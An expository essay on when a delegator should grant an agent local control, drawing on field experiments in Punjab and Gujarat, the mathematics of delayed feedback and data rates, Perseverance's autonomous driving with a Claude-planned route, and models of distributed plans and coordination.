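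Park applies the distinction to commercial AI systems that advise managers. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager signs every decision. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, from before and after the "alignment" training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Across 20 either-or business decisions, the later version of Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it. The commercial models were at least as rigid, although this evidence is indirect because Park could not compare them with earlier versions. A recommendation that hardly varies with the circumstances gives a manager little information about them. The manager also can't renegotiate the system's priorities, because the vendor set them in training.

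### Purchasing officers in Punjab

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, gave some government purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, more autonomy and measured the effect on the prices they paid. When a teacher asks for pens, for example, the officer collects quotes and chooses a supplier. Before the supplier is paid, the officer has to send the paperwork to the Accountant General, a separate federal agency whose staff can delay payment by demanding more documents.

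In June 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 of them took part. One group received more autonomy, another performance pay, a third both, and the fourth neither. Officers with more autonomy could spend 100,000 rupees, about $1,000, without the agency's prior approval. For other purchases, a checklist limited the documents the agency's staff could demand. Among officers eligible for performance pay, the bottom quarter received nothing and the rest received between half a month's and two months' salary, depending on their rank.

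The researchers compared 21,183 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, and adjusted for differences in quality. Autonomy reduced prices by 8 to 9% without any detectable change in what the officers bought. Performance pay alone reduced prices by about 3%, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The gain from autonomy seems to come mainly from removing a bad monitor rather than from officers' local knowledge. The researchers roughly measured how obstructive the agency's local staff were by the share of purchases those staff approved in the last month of the financial year, when officers were about to lose any money they had not spent. Autonomy reduced prices by up to 20% where that share was high and made no difference where it was low. Officers presumably knew their suppliers in both cases, so that knowledge probably doesn't explain the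 difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison before the experiment, which makes it weaker evidence than the average effect.

Their model explains why a monitor can make things worse. They illustrate it with invented prices for a single item. An honest officer pays 100, either on his own or under a good monitor. He pays 135 under a bad monitor, who demands a bribe or delays payment until suppliers charge more. A bad officer pays 123 on his own, 113 under a good monitor and 138 under a bad one. If half the officers and half the monitors are bad, independently of each other, the average price is 121.5 with monitoring and 111.5 without. If only one monitor in ten is bad, the average with monitoring falls to 109.5, slightly less than without it. In this example, a monitor has to be considerably more trustworthy than the officer before requiring approval in advance lowers the average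 price.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the owner hears the report and then decides in her own interest. In Punjab, the taxpayers had also delegated the decision to approve, to people with interests of their own. The experiment is therefore evidence against sending a choice back to the wrong person, but it does not show whether the officers could have reported usefully to a better one.

The reform removed the need for approval in advance, but auditors could still examine the officers' cash purchases after the end of the financial year. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. It also cautions that autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job, an effect the experiment could hardly detect because its officers were already in post.

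### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

A regulator's discretion was valuable in the Indian state of Gujarat because of what the regulator knew. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules prescribe, so it chooses which ones to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the board, in which half of 960 industrial plants received extra inspections.

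The board did not choose which plants received the extra inspections. According to J-PAL's summary of the design, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each plant in the treatment group received one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 0.66 chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. In the year before the experiment, plants in both groups had received about 1.2. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) explain in their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* that the officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the experiment, so they could not treat those reports differently.

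The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. To separate the effect of more inspections from that of less discretion, Duflo and colleagues built a model of the board's behaviour and fitted it to the experiment. In the model, the board concentrates on the plants it expects to be dirtiest. Half the plants get less than one discretionary inspection a year, while the worst may get ten. In simulations, the inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number assigned at random.

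The threefold figure comes from the simulations, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. It also compares discretion with a lottery, which uses no knowledge. Even poor information should beat a lottery, and Duflo and colleagues found that the board's information about pollution was poor. They conclude that better monitoring of emissions would reduce pollution further. Their results show that the board's knowledge made its discretion valuable, but leave open whether the board could have reported that knowledge or written it into a rule.

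*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on the US workplace safety agency OSHA, suggests that a rule can sometimes do better. It used inspections that the agency had assigned at random to estimate which workplaces benefit most from a visit. On average, an inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the following five years. By sending inspectors where an algorithm predicted the greatest benefit, the agency could avert 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspected, at no extra cost. These estimates are preliminary, and nobody had yet assigned inspections this way.

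If the estimates are right, anyone with the agency's records and a suitable algorithm could have worked out which workplaces to inspect and written instructions accordingly. The knowledge needed for that choice would then be neither tacit nor confined to the people on the spot, and the third premise would fail for it. But the records contained this knowledge only because the agency had inspected some workplaces picked by lottery, rather than by anyone's judgement about the likely worst offenders.

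## When a task is too fast or too physical to steer from a distance

Suppose the owner of the flooded house could use a camera and a robot arm to work in her kitchen from abroad. She would no longer need the plumber's hands or, if she had learned the trade, his expertise. But she would still have to see what the arm was doing, decide on a correction and send it while it was still the right one. For some tasks this is impossible, however well she understands what she sees, so steering from a distance cannot replace the agent's local control.

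In a feedback loop, an agent repeatedly senses, decides and acts. If there is a delay anywhere in the loop, each action responds to a situation that has already passed. A hotel guest turns the shower tap towards hot, feels no change because the warmer water is still in the pipe, and turns it further. When the hot water arrives it scalds him, and he turns the tap too far the other way. He can avoid this by turning the tap a little at a time and waiting, because the temperature stays roughly the same while he waits. Waiting doesn't work for someone balancing a stick on a fingertip, because a small lean grows by itself.

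### The longest delay that feedback can bear

Let *x* be the deviation from the desired position, and suppose that without correction it grows at a rate *a*, so that x′ = ax. A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it measures, with strength *k*. If its correction takes effect τ seconds after the measurement, then

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ).

The correction has to outweigh the growth, so *k* must be larger than *a*. But if *k* is too large, the controller overshoots, and each swing is wider than the last. On the border between swings that die away and swings that grow, the deviation oscillates steadily, as x = cos ωt. Substituting this into the equation gives two conditions:

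a = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ.

Dividing the second by the first, and writing θ for ωτ, gives

tan θ / θ = 1/(aτ).

For any angle θ between zero and a right angle, tan θ is larger than θ, so the left side is greater than 1. The border therefore exists only if aτ is less than 1, and the strengths that work lie between *a* and *a*/cos θ. At aτ = 0.5, the controller can push with any strength between *a* and about 2.5*a*. At 0.9 the upper limit is about 1.17*a*, and at 1 no strength works. A deviation that grows at rate *a* doubles every 0.69/*a* seconds, so keeping aτ below 1 means the whole loop must take less than about 1.44 doubling times.

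A falling rod gathers speed, so whoever balances it has to react to how fast it is falling as well as how far it leans. For a uniform rod of length L, *Virtual stick balancing* gives the longest tolerable delay as √(4L/3g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Solving for L gives the shortest rod that a controller of this kind can balance:

L = ¾gτ².

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the shortest length that can be balanced is 0.75 × 9.81 × 0.1², or about 7 cm. With a delay of one second, it is 7.4 m, roughly the height of a two-storey house. If the owner's robot arm responded half a second late, she could not use it to balance anything shorter than about 1.8 m.

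*Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds for the delay in human balancing. By the formula above, the shortest rod a person could balance would then be between 5 and 36 cm. The same article models a different pendulum, whose minimum length is gτ², a third longer. The minimum depends on the apparatus, but in both models multiplying the delay by ten multiplies the minimum length by a hundred.

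### How much information the link must carry

A link can also carry too little information. Suppose the error is now multiplied by *a* at each step, and a sensor on the spot can send the distant controller one of M messages per step. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the smallest M that can keep the error from growing without limit is the whole part of *a*, plus one. A message chosen from M possibilities carries up to log₂M bits, so the link has to carry more than log₂*a* bits per step. Engineers call this the data-rate theorem.

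Take *a* = 2, and suppose the controller knows only that the error lies within C centimetres of zero on either side. One bit, meaning "left" or "right", halves the range of possible errors. The error then doubles, which restores the range to its former width, and a new disturbance of up to B centimetres widens it further. With M messages, the next value of C is (2/M)C + B. If C starts at 8 and B is 1, the uncertainty develops as follows:

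| Messages per step | Bits per step | C after 1 step | C after 2 steps | C after 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

If several quantities are unstable at once, their requirements add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general formula, which is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which the unstable quantities grow.

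These rates are low. The lean of a one-metre rod grows at about 3.8 per second, so controlling it requires about 5.5 bits per second. Even a bad telephone line carries far more, so the theorem alone seldom rules out steering from a distance. But it assumes a sensor that has already measured the deviation and selects the right message. A link that carries camera pictures needs a much higher rate, and if a device on the agent's side reduces the pictures to a few useful bits, that side already has some competence of its own.

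### Whether prediction can make up for delay

The limit on aτ applies to a controller that reacts to an old measurement as if it were current. A better controller could calculate where the rod will be when the correction arrives. With a perfect model and no disturbances, the delay would then do no harm. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to links with a constant delay, so delay by itself does not make control impossible.

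People who balance sticks may well predict in this way. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) simulated one controller that reacts to delayed measurements and another that compensates for the delay by predicting. Both relied on an internal model. The study compared them with 31 people balancing a 90 cm stick, six of whom had practised for many days.

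To steer by prediction, a distant delegator needs a model, which requires local knowledge the delegator may lack. To predict how a seized valve will respond to a wrench, for example, the owner would have to know how far it has corroded. A model also can't foresee every disturbance. Suppose a draught tilts a motionless, upright one-metre rod by 1° just after the last measurement. After 0.1 seconds the tilt has grown to only 1.07°, but after one second it is about 23°, and after two seconds the rod is on the floor. Prediction lets a controller tolerate a longer delay, but how much longer depends on how small the unforeseen disturbances are and how quickly their effects grow.

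### Moving and waiting

In many tasks, the situation doesn't get worse while nobody acts. A block stays where it is put, so the operator of a distant arm can make a move, wait to see the result, and make another. In the 1960s Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied remote manipulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. McCandlish (1967) reports in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that Ferrell found a delay only slowed such work, although people had supposed it would make the work impossible.

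Ferrell's operators used a simple device that moved in two directions and grasped. They moved and waited so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take from the delay, the time the task took without a delay, and the number of separate moves.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the experiment under Sheridan's supervision with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He ran one videotape through two recorders to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. White noise in their headphones masked the sound of the motors.

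Nobody had told the subjects how to cope with the delay, but all of them moved, then waited. The total time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Precise positioning suffered most, because it took many small moves, each followed by a wait. Holding the control still for 3.5 seconds was also difficult, since even breathing could shift it.

Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without delay, and a remote operator must stop eight times to wait out any delay. With a 3.5-second delay the task takes about 48 seconds, and with a 25-minute delay it takes about three hours and twenty minutes. An operator with enough time can still do such a task remotely, so the agent needs local control only if the result is required sooner than the delay allows.

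Tasks that depend on touch are harder. Black had switched off the arm's force feedback, and his subjects sometimes pressed its jaws hard against the table without noticing, which kept the arm from moving sideways. But when the forces are sent back to the operator's hand, delay strongly tends to make the system unstable, as D'Amore (2016) notes in a doctoral dissertation on remote operation. The operator feels the resistance late and reacts to it, and the reaction reaches the arm later still. Engineers have had remedies for some time, the first adapted from transmission-line theory, but they have to design the link to counter the instability.

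McCandlish tried giving the machine some local control. His subjects used a simulated pair of fingers to put a block into a hole, and could start three automatic routines that responded to simulated sensors. One grasped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the hole, and the third set it down and released it. McCandlish wrote that a remote machine needed "some low-level intelligence" to work this way. While a routine was running, the computer ignored the operator's direct commands, except that the operator could switch the routine off.

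McCandlish gave the machine local control while the operator kept some oversight. This arrangement took more training than direct control, but it helped when the task was difficult to control directly. It spared the operators' attention more than it saved time. Some operators wanted to watch the automatic steps just to reassure themselves.

### Fast reflexes and slow plans

Human movement combines quick and slow control in a similar way. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019, published in PNAS in 2021), Nakahira, Liu and colleagues studied this with a driving task modelled on mountain biking. Volunteers steered along a winding trail while bumps disturbed the wheel, and the researchers varied the delay and accuracy of the steering.

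In a model of a rider on bumpy ground, a fast but inaccurate reflex corrects for the bumps, while a slower, more accurate layer plans the route. The planning layer has time to work because the rider can see a bend coming, whereas a bump may come without warning. The model also explains why the errors of the two layers add up. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) concludes more generally that combining a fast, inaccurate layer with a slow, accurate one can make the whole system both fast and accurate.

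The recursion from the data-rate theorem shows why speed can matter more than precision. If an error grows as quickly as the lean of a one-metre rod, with a new disturbance of up to B every tenth of a second, a sensor that sends one bit at the same interval holds the uncertainty at about 3.8B. If the sensor instead sends ten bits together once a second, the link carries the same amount of information, but the uncertainty reaches about 100B. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from disturbances that have grown unchecked since the last message.

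A delegator can therefore choose the route herself and let a simple mechanism on the spot handle the bumps, if the decision about the route can wait until her answer arrives.

### Driving on Mars

The rover Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021. On 11 October 2026, it set a record for the distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). Verma (2026), chief engineer for robotic operations at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, gives the distance as 45.22 km in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*.

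Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, and NASA rules out steering a rover with a joystick over that distance. At the speed of light, a signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts a one-way journey at about twenty minutes, which is right when Mars is near its farthest from Earth. Even with the planet's weaker gravity, someone on Earth could only balance a rod on Mars if it was some 6,300 km long, almost the width of the planet. (The formula assumes that gravity is the same along the whole rod, so by then it no longer applies.)

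A rover is easier to control than a rod because it can stop and stay where it is. For 28 years, human planners on Earth have studied images of the terrain, sketched a route as waypoints usually no more than 100 m apart, and sent the rover a complete plan. Like Black's subjects, they move and wait, but their moves are much longer.

Between waypoints, Perseverance can use its autonomous navigation system, AutoNav, which photographs the ground ahead, maps the hazards and plans a path round them while the rover keeps moving. According to NASA, AutoNav recognises large rocks and steep slopes but not sand, so the planners mark sandy areas as zones to avoid.

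Published figures for AutoNav's share of the driving differ. Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, gives about 90% of the distance, against about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. JPL's engineers also claim over 90% in Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), *Roving on the Edge*. But their own breakdown of the 42.3 km driven by 11 December 2025 has a lower figure for driving in which the rover found its own way round obstacles:

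| How the rover drove | Share of distance | Metres per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Found its own way round obstacles and forbidden zones | 75.28% | 92.67 |
| Checked for obstacles but stopped if it met one | 0.61% | 91.32 |
| Followed the path sent from Earth | 23.42% | 82.45 |

The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but still followed the path sent from Earth. The 75% figure is the better measure of local control because it covers the only mode in which the rover could change its route without instructions from Earth. That mode was also slightly faster on average than following the path from Earth, although engineers may have chosen different modes for different ground.

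Local control wasn't strictly necessary to cover the distance. Opportunity drove 45.16 km with very little of it, but took from 2004 to 2018 to do so, according to CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world*. Perseverance passed that mark in less than six years. The comparison is rough, because Perseverance has much better computers and both rovers often stopped for scientific work. Still, AutoNav mainly helps planners cover distance within a deadline. On 19 June 2025 the rover drove 411.7 m in one Martian day, navigating by itself for 403 m. NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* gives 699.9 m as its longest drive without human review.

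The planners also set the limits within which the rover controls itself. The rover measures its progress by tracking features in successive images, and it normally stops if the tracking fails. In late 2024 it reached a 75 m stretch of ground so featureless that the tracking failed 34 times, ending two drives early. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required the tracking to succeed only once every 20 m. They knew from the design that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward, and the ground was firm. The rover could not make that judgement, and the planners had time to make it because the rover was safely parked.

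Engineers have since moved another task from Earth to the rover. At the end of a drive, it can now work out where it is by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit. Maimone and colleagues report a successful run in February 2026. A single plan can now cover a longer drive, because uncertainty about the rover's position no longer has to build up until someone on Earth corrects it.

### An AI planner on Earth

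On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to NASA, Claude analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables.

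In the experiment, Claude did this slow planning work on Earth in place of the human route planners. The rover's own software still made the fast decisions on Mars, choosing its path between the waypoints. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation of the second drive that shows human planners why the software chose one path over the alternatives.

NASA's engineers could inspect Claude's plan before the rover moved, so the distance to Mars gave them no reason to let Claude act without approval. They also didn't strongly depend on it, since human planners had been doing the same work for decades. They may still have good reasons to use it, such as planning longer drives with fewer people. In October 2026 Verma wrote that the team was exploring using generative AI to propose how to steer AutoNav along the many legs of a long route, which would again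 be planning.

### How little intelligence a local loop needs

Neither the delay limit nor the data-rate theorem requires the local controller to be intelligent. To balance a rod, it needs two numbers, which set how strongly it reacts to the rod's lean and to the speed of the fall. Whoever sets these numbers decides in advance what the controller will do in any position.

Perseverance's arm has a similarly simple device for finding the surface of a rock, a flat plate with two contact switches. The arm lowers the plate until the switches trip. Maimone and colleagues needed to position another of the arm's instruments to within about half a millimetre, because it can no longer adjust its focus. Someone on Earth could find the surface only by moving the arm in tiny steps and waiting some 25 minutes after each. The switches let the arm detect contact without that wait, but like a thermostat,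 they only trigger a fixed response.

Falcone and Castelfranchi are therefore right that a physical skill may require a local control loop. Local control is more strictly necessary for a falling rod than for tasks delegated because of expertise or the cost of a call, since no amount of spending can make a signal travel faster than light. But as with the thermostat, the agent running the loop needs discretion only if nobody can write its rule in advance. If a plumber stops turning a seized valve because it feels about to snap, and he can't say what he felt, the owner needs his judgement as well as his physical skill.

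AutoNav has more freedom than the contact switch and less than the plumber. Like other planning programs, it has some choice in how to reach a waypoint but none in where the waypoints should lead.

At a place called Midtoya, the science team wanted Perseverance to reach an area of bedrock, but the rover's wheels slipped by more than 94% on sandy slopes of around 20°. A rover has to detect slipping on its own, because it could dig itself in long before a warning reached Earth. The science team had time to decide whether the bedrock was worth another attempt, and chose to send the rover elsewhere.

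## When plans, goals and knowledge are spread over several agents

At Midtoya, no single party had everything needed to plan a drive. The science team knew why the bedrock mattered, the planners on Earth knew the route and the rover's limits, and the rover detected how badly its wheels were slipping. Much ordinary work is similar. A delegator who cannot do a task alone often needs several agents, each with a different part of what it requires.

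Control is decentralised when several parties each make some of the decisions, and knowledge or goals are distributed when several parties each hold some of them. A general who hears every scout's report and gives every order has centralised control over distributed knowledge. Two clerks with identical files who each decide half the applications have decentralised control without distributed knowledge. Falcone and Castelfranchi's case for autonomy relies on the idea that distributed knowledge calls for decentralised decisions. When several agents make decisions, someone also has to make sure that those decisions fit together.

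### A plan that nobody knows in full

A delegator can hand over a whole plan or only part of it. In partial delegation, the agent can ignore the parts that belong to others. In open delegation, the delegator can ignore how the agent carries out its part. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that combining the two lets people collaborate in a plan "that they do not share and that nobody knows fully". They call this a truly distributed plan. Each part is still known to at least one party.

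Suppose the burst pipe has soaked the kitchen wiring. The owner, still abroad, hires a plumber to restore the water and an electrician to make the sockets safe.

| Part of the plan | Owner | Plumber | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the kitchen must be ready by spring, and the total budget | Knows | – | – |
| Which job comes first | Knows | – | – |
| Which pipes to replace, and how | – | Knows | – |
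| Which cables to replace, and how | – | – | Knows |

Somebody knows each row, but nobody knows them all.

This assurance covers only the steps in the plan, which may omit some that the result requires. For example, somebody has to close the wall once the pipe and cables are in place. The owner may assume that the plumber will do it, since he opened it, while the plumber assumes that she has booked a plasterer. The wall then stays open even though each of them knows their own part.

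### What partners must believe in common

Falcone and Castelfranchi cite the computer scientist Barbara Grosz's published lecture *Collaborative Systems* (1996) for the idea of a distributed plan. But *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) requires much more of partners than the 1999 paper does. In its theory of SharedPlans, a group has a collaborative plan only if its members mutually believe in a recipe for the task, though the recipe may be incomplete. Each member must also intend that the whole task succeeds and that the others succeed in their parts. Each part needs its own plan, which may belong to one member or to several.

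In the main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Neither has to know the details of the other's dish, so neither needs to know the full plan. But both must know how they will make the dessert, and they must avoid conflicts such as needing the same pan at the same time.

Grosz and Kraus distinguish between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetiser, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagne. This gives her a reason to leave him the pan he needs, but doesn't oblige her to cook any of the lasagne herself.

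The plumber and the electrician don't need such intentions. Each could do his job without knowing that the other exists. They are more like the workers Kate and Dan might hire to redo their floors, a case that Grosz and Kraus treat as contracting out. A distributed plan is easier to set up than a SharedPlan because the tradesmen don't have to agree on a recipe. The drawback is that only the owner, who is a thousand kilometres away, intends that both of them succeed.

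### Distributed knowledge and common knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines several senses in which a group can know a fact. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. Suppose the plumber knows that water has soaked the wall behind the cooker, and the electrician knows from a wiring diagram that a live cable runs through that wall. Together they have distributed knowledge that a live cable runs through a wet wall, but neither knows this individually, so neither has a reason to warn the other.

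Common knowledge is much stronger. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", and E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact is common knowledge if this holds at every level:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

A puzzle about muddy children shows that the higher levels matter. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He asks whether either can prove that she herself is muddy, and both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each reasons that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes the first time.

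Without the announcement, the children would have gone on answering no, because each knew that there was mud but not that the other knew. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Similarly, if the owner phones the tradesmen separately to say that the power will be off at three, both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she tells them together, it becomes common knowledge.

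### The coordinated attack

Halpern and Moses use a problem that Jim Gray introduced in 1978 to show that messages are a poor substitute for being in the same room. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

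General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows about the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so B will not attack. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A does not know whether that message arrived. Each message adds at most one level of knowledge, and a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels.

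To prove that no exchange of messages is enough, suppose that one is, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. This number cannot be zero, because B would then have heard nothing about an attack. So there is a last message, and its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

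The result depends on the generals' demand for certainty. Suppose A sends three messengers, each with an independent 0.9 chance of getting through, and attacks whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. The probability that A attacks alone is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Halpern and Moses also define weaker kinds of group knowledge that real systems can often attain. These are enough if the parties only have to act within a certain time of each other.

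Most joint work does not require simultaneous action. If an electrician has to cut the power before a plumber drills, one message is enough, because the plumber can wait until he hears that the power is off. If the message never arrives, he loses time but doesn't drill into a live cable.

If the generals had agreed on a time before they parted, their agreement would have been common knowledge from the start, and they would have needed no messenger. But if A then saw enemy reinforcements arrive overnight, he couldn't safely call off the attack, because B might not receive the cancellation. Instructions given in advance can coordinate the agents' actions, but they also make it harder for each agent to respond to what it finds.

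### When good local decisions spoil the whole

Goals, like knowledge, can be distributed among several agents. The owner wants a house she can sell in the spring, while the plumber is responsible for sound pipes and the electrician for safe wiring. Only the owner knows how the two jobs serve the sale and depend on each other, which is one reason for her to keep some oversight.

Falcone and Castelfranchi list "lack of coordination" among the ways in which an agent's well-meant initiative can harm the delegator. If an agent changes his part of a plan without considering the rest, he may interfere with another part or duplicate it. For example, the plumber leaves an electric pump running overnight to empty the cellar. The electrician arrives, finds a damp fuse box and cuts the power. The pump stops and the cellar floods again, although each man did his own task correctly.

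Good local decisions can also waste money without any emergency. Suppose the plumber can run the new pipe through the kitchen wall for €400 or under the floor for €550. The electrician can run a cable through the same part of the wall for €300 or above the ceiling for €350. If both choose the wall, they have to redo some of the work, which costs another €600. The owner's total bill depends on both choices:

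| | Cable in the wall | Cable above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe in the wall | €1,300 | €750 |
| Pipe under the floor | €850 | €900 |

If each tradesman considers only the cost of his own job, both choose the wall, and the owner pays the most. If each leaves the wall to the other, she pays €900. She could get the lowest bill by telling the electrician to keep his cable out of the wall, which decides one thing for him and leaves the other choices to him.

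That instruction is best only if the costs are what she expects. If the plumber finds that the wall is concrete and that running the pipe through it would cost €900, he will put the pipe under the floor. The cable should then go through the wall, but the electrician, following her instruction, puts it above the ceiling. She pays €900 instead of €850. A call from the plumber to the electrician would save her the €50, provided the electrician is free to change his route.

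### Why joint plans are hard to compute

The owner might try to avoid such mistakes by giving each tradesman a complete set of rules, chosen so that the tradesmen's actions fit together whatever each of them finds. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best such rules can be extremely hard.

In a Markov decision process, an agent acts in a series of steps. Each action changes the situation with known probabilities and earns a known reward, and the problem is to find the rules that earn the most on average. The difficulty depends on who acts and what they can observe:

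| Who acts | What they observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole situation | P-complete |
| One agent | Only clues to the situation | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Different clues for each agent | NEXP-complete |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE limits memory in the same way, but not time. NEXP contains problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. These results apply when the number of steps is smaller than the number of possible situations.

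No algorithm can solve every two-agent problem in polynomial time. Unlike many claims of intractability, this one does not depend on unproved assumptions, because mathematicians have proved that some problems in NEXP are not in P.

The two-agent problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the whole situation. Such agents have distributed knowledge of everything relevant, but the problem is still hard because each has to act without knowing what the other has seen. A lone agent can work out what to do after each series of observations separately. But the plumber's best action depends on what the electrician will do, which depends on what the electrician has seen. The plumber needs one action that works well across everything the electrician might have seen, and the electrician needs the same for the plumber. A planner therefore has to choose the actions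 for all these cases together.

Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a tiling puzzle, in which the tiles on a square board must match their neighbours. Each of two agents privately learns the location of one random square and has to name the tile that belongs there. They can avoid an expected loss only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the entire board. A task with a short description can therefore need an enormous joint plan, since a board width of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but gives a trillion squares.

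This result applies to the worst case. Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that even approximating the best plan can be as hard as finding it, but many real tasks have structure that makes them easier, as Chapman argued about universal plans. The result also doesn't support planning everything centrally, because the central planner would have to do the calculation.

Communication can make the problem much easier. If the two tradesmen told each other everything they had observed before taking each step, they could plan as one agent. Bernstein and colleagues mention an algorithm that remains practical when agents share their information at every step, even if it arrives one step late. A later algorithm handles agents who share information only every K steps, but the number of states to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. A daily phone call between the tradesmen may therefore help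 the owner more than a better set of rules.

### Coordination against adaptation

If agents can talk to each other, the delegator has to decide whether they should settle matters between themselves or refer them to her. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that a large firm needs a managerial hierarchy, and that without one it is little more than a federation of autonomous offices. Alfred Sloan, president of General Motors, gave its divisions wide authority. In 1923 he set up a committee where their engineers could exchange ideas, but he left each division's specific problems to its manager.

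Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, try to reconcile these views with a model of a firm that has two divisions. Each manager privately observes his local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂. The firm has to make two decisions, d₁ and d₂, each of which should suit local conditions but also be close to the other. Apart from a constant, the first division's profit is

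−(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The first term is the loss from poor adaptation and the second is the loss from poor coordination, so δ measures how much coordination matters. Each manager weights his own division's profit by λ and the other's by 1 − λ, where λ lies between ½ and 1. Headquarters weights the two profits equally but observes neither θ₁ nor θ₂.

Under centralisation, the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralisation, they report to each other and each makes his own decision. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, reports are free to send and cannot be verified, and no one who receives a report can commit in advance to how they will use it.

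Alonso and colleagues show that centralisation is better only if both the managers' bias and the need for coordination, δ, are large enough. If λ is above ½ but below 17/28, or about 0.61, decentralisation is strictly better for any finite δ above zero. In that range, each manager cares up to about 1.55 times as much about his own division as about the other.

The need for coordination, δ, affects how honestly managers report. When δ is large, headquarters pulls both decisions towards a compromise. Each manager then exaggerates his local conditions to move the compromise his way, so headquarters learns less. Managers who report to each other exaggerate less as δ grows, because each gives more weight to what the other tells him.

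The model's formulas give the following expected losses, as multiples of the total variance in local conditions:

| δ | λ = 0.6, headquarters decides | λ = 0.6, managers decide | λ = 1, headquarters decides | λ = 1, managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1507 | 0.1458 | 0.1660 | 0.1576 |
| 1 | 0.4214 | 0.4196 | 0.4600 | 0.5000 |
| 4 | 0.4955 | 0.4952 | 0.5389 | 0.5667 |

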